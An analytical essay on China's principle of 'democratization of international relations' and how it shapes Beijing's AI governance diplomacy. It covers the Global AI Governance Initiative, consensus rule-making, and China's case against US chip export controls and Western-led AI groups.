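# China's "democratization of international relations" principle in AI governance diplomacy

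## What China means by democracy between states

"Democratization of international relations" (国际关系民主化) is the Chinese foreign policy principle that all states, whatever their size, wealth or political system, should share in making international rules. Chinese leaders have applied the phrase to security, trade and finance since the turn of the century. They now also apply it to artificial intelligence, both in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of non-binding proposals that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, and in arguing for the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026.

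The clearest official definition is in *China: Democracy That Works* (2021), a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) written mainly to defend China's own political system. The State Council Information Office published it on 4 December of that year, five days before President Joe Biden opened a Summit for Democracy without China. The paper defines democracy within a country as the people being masters of that country, and democracy between countries as "democratic relations between nations". The office wrote that all countries should make international rules, all parties should govern global affairs, and all should share the fruits of development.

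The office also called it undemocratic to judge other countries by one's own standards, or to make them copy one's political system through the threat of force or a "color revolution", Beijing's term for popular uprisings that it blames on foreign backing. The principle therefore holds both that countries should have a say in common rules and that others should not interfere in their domestic affairs, and much of the argument about it concerns that combination.

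### The phrase in Chinese and in English

The Chinese phrase ends in 化, a suffix that marks a process, like the English "-ization". Official translators have not settled on one equivalent. In the 2021 white paper, the heading 推动国际关系民主化, literally "promote the democratization of international relations", became "Promoting Democracy in International Relations". A few paragraphs later, the Chinese text urges countries to carry forward the "spirit of democracy" (民主精神) and to treat one another as equals. The English version urges them to uphold a "principle of democracy", which sounds more like a rule.

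In *Deeply Understanding the Major Historical Significance of the Global Governance Initiative*, China's foreign minister, Wang (2025), described the "democratization of international relations" as a trend of the times and then called for faster progress toward "greater democracy in international relations". Both phrases refer to the same doctrine, so a search of English documents for only one of them will miss much of the record.

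### From the Five Principles to the Global Governance Initiative

The oldest part of the idea is the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence: respect for each other's sovereignty and territory, non-aggression, non-interference, equality with mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. *The Democratization of International Relations*, by the Chinese scholar Wei Zongyou (2013), traces the idea from these principles through six decades of leaders' statements. The full Chinese version of the study, *推动国际关系民主化*, reports that Premier Zhou Enlai put the principles to an Indian delegation in 1953, and that the two governments wrote them into an agreement on Tibet in April 1954. That December, Mao Zedong told the Burmese prime minister, U Nu, that large states should have no special rights and that relations between states of any size should be equal and "democratic".

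In a 2025 entry for Decoding China, a Berlin project that explains Chinese political terms, the sinologist Marina Rudyak argues that the principles also defended Beijing's core interests from the start. In Rudyak's account, they let Beijing treat foreign support for Taiwan's independence, or criticism of its policy in Tibet, as a breach of basic norms. The 1954 agreement with India fits this reading, since it was itself about Tibet.

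In the 1970s China adopted the language of the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of mostly post-colonial states that joined neither Cold War bloc. According to Rudyak, "democratization" then combined sovereignty and resistance to both superpowers with a demand for more say for the Third World. Deng Xiaoping preferred the phrase "new international political and economic order", but Wei finds that Jiang Zemin formally raised the democratization of international relations at the UN's Millennium Summit in September 2000. Jiang's formula had the same two parts as the later white paper's: each government and people manages matters within its own sovereignty, and all of them settle world affairs by consultation.

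The party adopted the phrase soon afterwards. Ni and Wang (2003), in *再论国际关系民主化*, report that the Communist Party's 2002 congress listed it among four features of the age, alongside economic globalization, a multipolar world and diverse models of development. In an earlier article, which they describe as China's first on the subject, Ni and Wang wrote that the old balance of power allowed democracy only among the great powers, and that genuine democracy between states became possible only after 1945, when colonial empires collapsed and new states could take part. Hu Jintao then made the phrase a leading slogan, telling the UN in 2005 that the goal was still unmet and returning to it in his reports to the party congresses of 2007 and 2012.

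Writing at the end of the Hu years, Wei found four dimensions in the principle:

- In politics, states respect one another and consult as equals.
- In economics, they cooperate so that globalization benefits poor countries as well as rich ones.
- In security, they settle disputes peacefully and build trust, where the older approach relied on alliances and arms.
- In culture, they accept that civilizations and social systems differ.

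In Wei's scheme, sovereign independence is the precondition for democratization, equal consultation is the means, opposition to hegemony is the most prominent feature, and a new international order is the goal. Wei hardly discusses voting rules. The reading is generous, because in the 2007 report that supplies much of the scheme, Hu applied "democratization" only to politics and gave economics, culture and security their own slogans. Wei also writes sympathetically, counting Chinese aid to liberation movements and China's exit from an unequal dialogue with the G8 as practice of the same principle. The study is good evidence of what leaders said but weaker evidence that one idea guided their actions.

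The principle is now part of the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed on 1 September 2025 at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic group. The first of the initiative's five "core concepts" is sovereign equality, and the others concern respect for international law, cooperation through multilateral bodies, people's wellbeing and practical results. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) places the call for greater democracy under sovereign equality. Its first criticism of existing institutions is that they underrepresent the Global South, and it names AI, cyberspace and outer space as fields that still lack rules. On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office expanded on the initiative in a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), which counts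 nearly 160 countries and international organizations as supporters without saying what their support commits them to.

### Equal standing, a seat, or an equal vote

Democracy between states can mean at least three things. It can mean that states have equal legal standing, so international law gives each the same basic rights. It can mean that each state has a seat in the negotiation, so it can speak and propose changes while a rule is still in draft. Or it can mean that states have equal weight in the decision, so every vote counts the same. A state can easily have one of these without the others. Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000 people, has full legal standing but no seat at the G7, and its seat at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) carries almost no weight.

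Chinese officials promise all states equal legal standing without reservation. The State Council Information Office called sovereign equality the first principle of the UN Charter and applied it to every country, strong or weak. Officials promise all states a role in global governance almost as plainly. The office wrote that a select few developed nations cannot dominate global governance, and the foreign ministry told states to avoid all "discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements".

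China's official wording is inconsistent on whether countries should have equal weight in decisions. In 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said every country has the right to "participate in, make decisions in and benefit from" global governance as equals. The English white paper of June 2026 instead says "participate in, deliberate on, and benefit from", which is weaker because deliberating does not necessarily include deciding. The difference may only reflect translation, since the white paper elsewhere describes multilateralism as collective decision-making among all countries. Still, neither document contains a voting rule. For particular institutions, both call for more representation for developing countries, but not for an equal vote.

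Giving each state one vote gives people in populous countries much less weight than people in small ones. China, with 1.4 billion citizens, would be among the biggest losers if this rule spread to bodies whose decisions are binding, so it might hesitate to support that. In the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members, 97 states make a majority. On UN population estimates for 2025, the 97 least populous members, from Tuvalu up to countries the size of Austria and Israel, have roughly 280 million people between them, or about 3.4 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. The two-thirds majority that the Assembly requires on important questions could come from 129 states with about 9 percent of the world's people. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people but only two votes.

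The Security Council gives its members unequal power. China is one of five permanent members, any of which can block a substantive resolution alone. In the 2026 white paper, China supports Council reform, with more places for developing countries and special arrangements for Africa, but does not propose limiting or giving up the veto. It also complains that "a certain major power" has blocked Council resolutions, which the veto permits. The reforms China supports would give more countries a seat but leave voting power unequal.

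At the IMF, votes follow financial quotas that roughly track economic size, on top of a small equal allotment for each member. The United States holds about 16.5 percent of the votes and China about 6 percent. The most important decisions need 85 percent, so the United States can block them alone. China's State Council Information Office describes a "democratic deficit" there, but China has objected only to the present weights, not to weighted voting itself. The office proposes realigning quotas to better reflect the world economy, which would keep votes tied to economic size and raise China's share. One state, one vote would cut China's share to about half of one percent.

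These texts promise standing and a seat, and use the language of equal decision-making without committing to a mechanism for it. That position is defensible, since few large countries would accept a pure one-state, one-vote rule on matters they care about. But it means the word "democratic" alone cannot settle how a new institution should make decisions.

### The objection about citizens

Rudyak makes the more basic objection that Hu's version of the slogan equated democracy with equality among states and left out democracy within them. Under Xi, the slogan implies shifting power toward developing countries without adopting liberal-democratic norms. It also comes with a definition of interference broad enough to include outside criticism. A government that silences its own citizens can then describe foreign complaints about this as an attack on democracy between states.

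The 2021 white paper gives the objection some support. The State Council Information Office wrote that the future of the world should rest with "all peoples", and in the next sentence that "all countries" should make international rules. The second claim follows from the first only if governments speak for their people. The office also insisted that all countries are equals, but in the same chapter it played down equal votes among citizens, calling "One Person, One Vote" one democratic principle among several.

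China's defenders have a good legal reply in the UN Charter, which bases the organization on the sovereign equality of its members and sets no condition on how they govern themselves. Monarchies, one-party states and liberal democracies each have one vote in the General Assembly. If a seat depended on domestic democracy, somebody would have to decide which states qualified. The office's 2021 complaint about "self-appointed judges" would then be a strong one, because the judges would probably be powerful states with interests of their own.

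The reply is a sound defence of equal standing. No state should lose its place in a negotiation because of its constitution, and a body that aimed to set worldwide rules could hardly work if states were excluded on that basis. The reply is less convincing as a reason to call the principle "democratic", because the Charter rule is about equality. The Charter also lists respect for human rights among the UN's purposes, so it is hard to treat criticism of a state's human rights record as a breach of the Charter. Beijing does not say that domestic democracy is irrelevant, either. In 2021 the office called China a "faithful and exemplary actor" in democracy both at home and abroad, so outsiders have reason to examine that claim.

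### Repairing the order or replacing it

Critics also doubt that China wants only a fairer version of the present system. Hope (2026), in *White Paper Promotes New World Order*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, reads the June white paper as a bid to displace the United States and the West with the backing of the Global South. The white paper states that the current system needs neither demolition nor complete replacement, and the foreign ministry said much the same in 2025. Hope calls such assurances a red herring, arguing that white papers are meant to persuade and that people close to the government speak more freely. One of them, the head of a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, described the shift to a new system as historically inevitable.

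This evidence varies in strength. Hope cites the phrase about establishing a new political and economic order as a commitment that the white paper repeats, but the official English text lists it among ideas from earlier decades of Chinese diplomacy. The surrounding commentary is better evidence of ambition, though its writers do not set policy. Hope also concedes that Beijing will not try to build a whole new set of institutions, since this would probably fail and would alienate the countries whose support it needs. Hope instead forecasts gradual change, mostly through existing bodies, with China gaining influence over time.

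On that reading, the forecast and the denial can both be true, because the UN can stay at the center while the states that lead it change. The State Council Information Office writes openly of China's "leadership of global governance", which is in some tension with the promise that no country will dominate. Leadership also costs money. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, describes the white paper as a balancing act between global ambitions and financial restraint.

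## How the principle appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure program. The United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit two weeks later. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Huang argues that the timing helped China set the tone. China also attended the British summit and endorsed its declaration, so the initiative did not replace cooperation with Western governments.

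The initiative has no legal force. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) introduces its proposals with the words "we would like to suggest" and places no obligation on any state. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China's UN ambassador, Zhang (2023), sent the text to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document, which does not mean that the Assembly approved it.

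The phrase "democratization of international relations" does not appear in the Chinese or English version of the initiative. The word "democracy" occurs once, in a list of humanity's common values. Any link to the principle therefore has to be inferred from individual clauses.

### The clauses that carry the principle

The closest match to the principle is a sentence stating that every state should have the same right to build and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". This repeats older language about equality between large and small states, and the inclusion of "social system" gives a one-party state the same claim as a liberal democracy. The right implies at least that no state should stop another from building AI, and the initiative goes on to oppose exclusive groups and coercive measures that would do so. It is less clear whether any state must also supply the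 technology. In the English text, China "calls for" countries to share knowledge and release AI under open-source terms, which let anyone use and adapt it. The Chinese text, which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission alongside the English, uses the weaker 鼓励, "encourage".

The Global AI Governance Initiative applies non-interference to commerce by stating that suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty of the countries that receive their products and "strictly abide by their laws". The Chinese text, but not the English, adds that suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of those laws. A small country could find this useful against a much richer foreign company. But the clause protects governments more than users. If the receiving country's law required chatbots to hide criticism of the president, a supplier that followed the clause would hide it.

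On rule-making, China calls for "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making" and for more "representation and voice" for developing countries. The Chinese word for "voice", 发言权, literally means the right to speak, which is less than a vote. The initiative does not allot seats or votes.

China also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about an institution to govern AI. Huang writes that developing nations "call the shots" at the UN, unlike in the G7 or the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. This is true of the General Assembly, where they hold most of the votes, but not of the Security Council. Supporting discussions is a cautious commitment, since it leaves open what the institution would do and whether its decisions would be binding.

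In the final clause, China calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in both the development and the governance of AI. "Equal rules" could mean that every country faces the same rules, or that every country has the same part in writing them. For example, a limit on models trained with enormous computing power would formally apply to every country but would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China. It would be an equal rule in the first sense even if some countries had no part in writing it.

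### A say in the rules and access to the technology

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China claims for every country both a say in the rules for AI and access to the technology. A country has a say if it helps to draft or decide the rules, and it has access if it can obtain the chips, models, data and training it needs to build or use AI. A country can have either without the other.

A country could have a full vote in a world AI body and still have no data centers and few engineers. Another could download a Chinese or American model for free and adapt it to a local language, but have no say in how the developer trained it or which international rules apply to it. The two goals can even conflict. If every state had a say, a majority might decide that some models are too dangerous to release openly, which would reduce access for everyone.

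Access to AI technology can also weaken a country's say in negotiations. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the systems and training provided abroad by Chinese companies such as Huawei, iFlytek and Hikvision will probably give Beijing more chances to embed its preferred standards there. A government that runs its public services on one supplier's technology may find it harder to oppose that supplier's home state in a negotiation. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, who defend China's approach, also worry about dependence. They want cooperation to extend beyond equipment purchases and short courses to local computing power, data governance and models for languages with little training data.

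China's first summary of the initiative emphasized access more than representation. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued on the day of the speech, lists aid to developing countries among the core components but omits the call for their greater representation. It does include the UN discussions, so the omission may only be for brevity.

### What consensus would do to a safety rule

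The official English text uses "consensus" for two Chinese terms. The call for consensus-based decision-making uses 协商一致, the standard Chinese term at the UN for a procedure in which a decision passes only if no participating state objects. The same clause ends with the hope of "broad consensus", where the Chinese is 共识, a shared view that could exist even if a few participants disagree. The procedural term matters more for binding rules.

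Suppose 150 states want a treaty under which international inspectors test the most powerful AI models before release, and one country with leading AI companies objects. If decisions require consensus, that country can block the treaty alone. The other states can weaken the proposal until it accepts, perhaps by making the tests voluntary or leaving them to each developer's own government. Otherwise, the body adopts nothing. The other states could still sign a treaty among themselves outside the body, but it would not bind the country where the companies build the models. They would also risk becoming another group that makes rules without the rest, although a treaty open to every state would be easier to defend against that criticism.

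Majority voting would not force the objector to comply either, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, but it would allow the treaty to be adopted. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Within a week, supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, then joined in 2020. A vote can thus produce a rule that a reluctant power later accepts, even when consensus has failed.

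Talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva since 2014, are a more recent example. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that any text would need consensus. At the midpoint of a review conference that November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. The 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). These talks and their procedures are independent of China's initiative, but the initiative would give a single objector the same power to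 block agreement.

There is a serious case for consensus because a safety treaty without the countries that build the most advanced models might do little for safety, and those countries are more likely to carry out rules they have accepted. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the problem as balancing progress against the legitimacy of outcomes reached by consensus.

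Consensus also gives every country, from Tuvalu to the United States, the same formal power to block a decision, but it favors countries that are content without a rule. Few binding international rules on AI exist, so the countries with the leading companies, including China, would lose the most freedom under new ones. Developing countries could use consensus to block rules that would hurt them, but any other country could also block the rules they want.

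### Whether only states may take part

In the opening paragraphs of the Global AI Governance Initiative, China welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individuals, along with governments and international organizations, to promote AI governance together. The clause on consensus also encourages "active involvement from multiple stakeholders". Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore misdescribes the text in reading it as holding that "countries should be the only actors involved" in international cooperation on AI.

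Beijing has been wary of the American-backed system of internet governance since the 1990s, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). American diplomats wanted companies and civil society to help run that system, whereas Carnegie says China now seeks support from the Global South for a "state-centric governance vision".

Natorski is also right that in most AI forums, including those of the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, governments consult other groups but keep the final decisions for themselves. The initiative fits this pattern. Companies and individuals may "promote" governance, but only countries have equal rights and a claim to representation. A civil organization that accepted China's welcome would have no basis in the text for demanding a vote.

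### The Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan

China returned to these themes at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 2024 conference issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), and the 2025 conference published the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Neither text names the governments that agreed to it. The initiative and these two texts each contain different promises about participation.

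| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" | In developing and governing AI | In developing and using AI | Absent |
| "Representation and voice" of developing countries | Included | Included | Absent |
| Consensus-based decision-making | Included | Absent | Absent |
| United Nations | Discussions about a new institution | "Main channel" | "Main channel", with a scientific panel and a global dialogue |
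| Companies, researchers and citizens | Invited to promote governance | Invited to play "their due roles", with public consultation | Invited, with a separate point on multi-stakeholder governance |

The 2024 change from governing to using AI turned a promise about both rules and technology into one about technology alone. The declaration still called for more representation for developing countries, and it went further than the initiative on citizens by proposing public consultations and surveys "to include the public in decision-making on AI", though it did not explain how governments should use the answers. This proposal is the closest any of the three texts comes to democracy within countries.

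In the 2025 plan, developing countries appear mostly as recipients of laboratories, training and data. The plan still lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles, but Liu (2025), in the sympathetic China Daily commentary *A new paradigm*, puts the alignment of AI with development goals at the center of the plan. China's July 2026 plan has a similar emphasis. Its eight areas include better data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

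The 2025 Action Plan does not show that China gave up on a say for developing countries. It backed two specific UN bodies, which may help a small state more than a general phrase about its voice. Five weeks later, China's Global Governance Initiative again raised the underrepresentation of the Global South. The Action Plan may have been a practical document that left questions about who decides to other documents. Still, it covers what developing countries should receive at length and includes very little about what they should decide.

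### Early critics and a Chinese defence

The Lowy Institute commentary describes the initiative as part of China's effort to push back against Washington. In this view, Beijing wants to make American limits on advanced chips look illegitimate while presenting itself as the Global South's partner in development. Huang likewise sees access to AI and national sovereignty as Beijing's priorities, with support from developing countries as a further benefit.

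Huang is also wary of high-minded language because in 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that, in Huang's view, would have banned China's own practices. ChinaTalk's editor adds in a note that the initiative's call for open-source AI was awkward because China's internet regulator had recently banned Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models.

These points are good evidence about motive and consistency, but they do not show that the complaint about representation is false. Huang accepts this, arguing that liberal democracies are obliged to give developing countries a voice. If they do not, those countries may find a place only in forums where China has too much influence. Huang also sees room for cooperation on safety, because the initiative's proposals for risk-based testing and human control resemble Western ones.

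Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies argued for the initiative in a January 2024 essay, which *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (Backer, 2024) reproduces with an English translation. Lu argues that Western countries monopolize AI rule-making, often in "small circles". In Lu's view, developing countries take little part, partly because of that monopoly and partly because their AI industries are weak and they have little motivation to join. On this account, the remedy must combine open institutions with practical help.

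This is the best reason for claiming a say in the rules and access to technology together, since a delegation without technical staff gains little from a seat. Lu is less convincing on how the initiative would deliver either. Lu praises it as a "non-binding open framework" that countries can adapt to their own needs, but a voluntary framework cannot guarantee equal rules or make a powerful state share its technology.

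Lu also presents the initiative as an appeal on behalf of developing countries. Natorski reports that around 40 states, mainly from the Global South, took part in workshops about it, but that the organizers never published the full list. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly which governments took part or whether they accept China as their spokesman.

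## The case against US export controls and exclusive AI groups

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China claims an equal right to AI and then opposes both "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but most readers probably understood China to mean the United States, which had released its second round of limits on chip sales to China on 17 October 2023, one day before Xi announced the initiative.

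Together with the rest of the initiative, the two sentences support an argument in four steps:

1. Every state has an equal right to develop AI.
2. Developing AI takes advanced chips.
3. A few states decide who may buy those chips.
4. Those states therefore decide how far other countries can develop AI, and the other countries have no say.

How well this holds depends a good deal on what the controls cover.

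### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chip manufacturing, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia, the American designer of most of the leading AI chips, responded by making weaker versions of its chips that it could still sell to China. The 2023 rule changed the technical limits to catch those versions and extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, because chips sold there might end up in China.

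The controls apply outside the United States. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but Washington claims authority over them because they depend on American technology. It also considers who owns the buyer. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that a company headquartered in China needs a license wherever it receives the chips.

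### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all the world's countries into three tiers and set limits for each. The figures below are in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training AI.

| Tier | Countries | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | No national cap |
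| Middle tier | Roughly 150, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Israel and Poland | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | Licenses normally refused |

The exceptions for the middle tier were generous. A company could buy about 1,700 chips a year outside the cap, and a company that passed an American security review could buy up to 320,000 over two years. A government could double its national cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security standards. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) says the bureau wanted a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries.

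The US AI Diffusion Rule fits China's argument better than any other American measure. The US government assigned every country to a tier, and countries in the middle tier had no vote on their placement or on the cap on their AI chip imports. The tiers divided the European Union, with ten members at the top and 17 in the middle. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", which is hard to read as a purely defensive aim.

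The same example also shows that the argument can be overstated. Each middle-tier country had the same basic cap of 50,000 chips, so Tuvalu could have bought as many as India. Tuvalu, and probably most of the tier, planned to buy far fewer, and a lack of money, electricity and engineers would have held them back before the cap did. The argument holds for countries that planned very large data centers, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, because Washington would have set a ceiling on their development.

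The rule also failed, partly because outsiders objected. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, warned that pressing countries to choose between the United States and China could drive them toward China. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and American partners and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Countries without a vote therefore had some influence, although the US government made the decision.

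### The rules in force in December 2026

The formal rescission came only in November 2026, in a new rule that tightened other controls. By then the Trump administration had also loosened some controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, allows case-by-case review of sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse. Among other conditions, the seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and shipments to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The bureau still presumes refusal for more powerful chips.

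The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on the 19th and deals with chips that Chinese companies use without importing them, for example by renting computing power from a data center in Malaysia. Anyone supplying advanced chips to such a center now needs a license if they know that it will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing capacity, which is equal to roughly 760 H200 chips.

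The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that they will be passed on. It exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if they meet reporting requirements. An American company building a data center in Malaysia may therefore avoid the license that a Malaysian company would need for the same chips. This supports China's complaint about unequal treatment better than anything in the rules on sales to China, because Malaysia is under no arms embargo. The bureau also threatened import restrictions and new license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

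Beijing responded on 17 November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying one country's laws to people and companies abroad. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

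Both ministries spoke mainly of Chinese companies, supply chains and understandings between the two governments. Guo did object to American interference in China's trade with other countries, but neither reported statement mentions an equal right to AI or the five countries' lack of a say. Two days later Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained open. Any government would raise a grievance like this directly with the government that caused it. Still, a deal between the two largest powers could settle which chips Malaysia or Brazil may buy without including either country in the talks, and the principle is supposed to prevent that.

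### A right to develop AI and a right to buy chips

A country's right to develop AI does not by itself oblige anyone to sell it the means. The initiative is not binding, and no treaty gives states a general right to buy chips. China has a somewhat better legal argument under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which restrict limits on exports but allow exceptions for security. It opened a WTO dispute over the chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO cannot review its security judgments, and it has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since before the dispute began. The State Council Information Office's June 2026 white paper complains about the blocked appointments with some justice, because other countries have few places to contest the strongest party's rules if that party can disable the appeals body.

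How many advanced chips a country needs depends on what it wants to do. Training a model to rival the best in the world takes tens of thousands of them, but adapting an existing model to a local language takes far fewer, and a company or university can rent them. The November rule does not stop a Kenyan university from renting computing power abroad. Chinese companies have also made adapting models easier by releasing open ones. Ren (2025), who teaches at Fudan University, argues in *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* that open models such as DeepSeek-R1, released by a Chinese company in 2025, give developing countries a better chance to benefit from AI, and that DeepSeek-R1 challenged assumptions about American dominance. If so, the controls have held China back less than its diplomats sometimes imply. But DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips, so its success does not show that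 such chips are unnecessary.

The argument is strongest in its claim that a few states decide who may buy advanced chips. Hardly any country can make these chips alone, so a buyer that Washington refuses has few good alternatives. The most advanced production depends on American designers, Taiwanese factories and machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The Dutch government also restricts sales of those machines to China.

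So a limited form of the conclusion is true. Washington and a few partners can decide, without another country's consent, whether it builds AI at the largest scale. They have much less control over whether it uses AI, regulates it or trains its own engineers.

### Who is in the exclusive groups

The initiative objects only to groups formed "to obstruct" other countries, so it would not object to a small club that wrote voluntary advice for its members. Chinese diplomats at the UN go further. In speeches quoted in *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), they also reject "imposing rules set by a few countries on others". The main Western-led groups are open to these two charges, obstructing others and making rules without them, to different degrees.

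The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. That October they published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. A handful of rich countries wrote the text, though the process doesn't block anyone from developing AI. Japan later launched a Friends Group, which had 49 countries and regions at its start in May 2024. Countries that join agree to support principles the G7 has already written, so they have less influence than if they had helped draft them.

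In November 2024, government institutes that test advanced AI formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, and they restrict no one's access to technology. Leaving China out is harder to defend on safety grounds, since Chinese companies build some of the most capable models. The exclusion does have a security rationale, because tests for dangerous abilities can reveal how to produce them. But methods agreed among ten members could easily become the ones everyone else has to use.

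Pax Silica comes closest to what the initiative describes. The US State Department launched this coalition in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. Early signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The coalition aims to reduce dependence on suppliers, plainly including China, that might use that dependence as leverage. Its members would say they are protecting themselves from obstruction. Beijing can fairly reply that reorganizing the supply chain around trusted partners leaves other countries with less. Membership does not guarantee access to chips either, since Singapore is a member and one of the five countries now facing the new license requirement.

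The best figures supporting the charge that exclusive groups make AI rules without other countries come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The body examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that only the seven G7 members took part in all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none. The count predates the 2025 Paris summit and Pax Silica.

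But these numbers support a complaint from Tuvalu better than one from China, because the sample included the G20's AI principles and the declaration of the Bletchley summit, and China had joined both. Britain invited China to that summit in November 2023 over the objections of some British politicians. The declaration was endorsed by the European Union and 28 countries, including China, Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. China, having been invited, accepted a text from an invitation-only meeting at which 165 UN members had no seat of their own.

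France and India chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Around 60 countries and organizations, including China, endorsed a statement that listed wider access to AI among its first priorities. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Most of the G7 signed with China and against Washington's wishes, which complicates the idea of a closed Western bloc.

### Security and staying ahead

American officials defend the controls as protection against military threats. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2023 rules by citing China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. In the November 2026 rule, it listed weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses of advanced AI. The danger is real and hard to control narrowly, because the same chip can train a translation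 program or a model that helps design weapons. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat.

But officials also say they want to stay ahead. In the January 2026 rule, the bureau cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Its conditions were meant partly to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". A lead in AI may well be a security interest, but it is a much broader one than stopping a particular weapon, and almost any commercial use of AI could threaten it.

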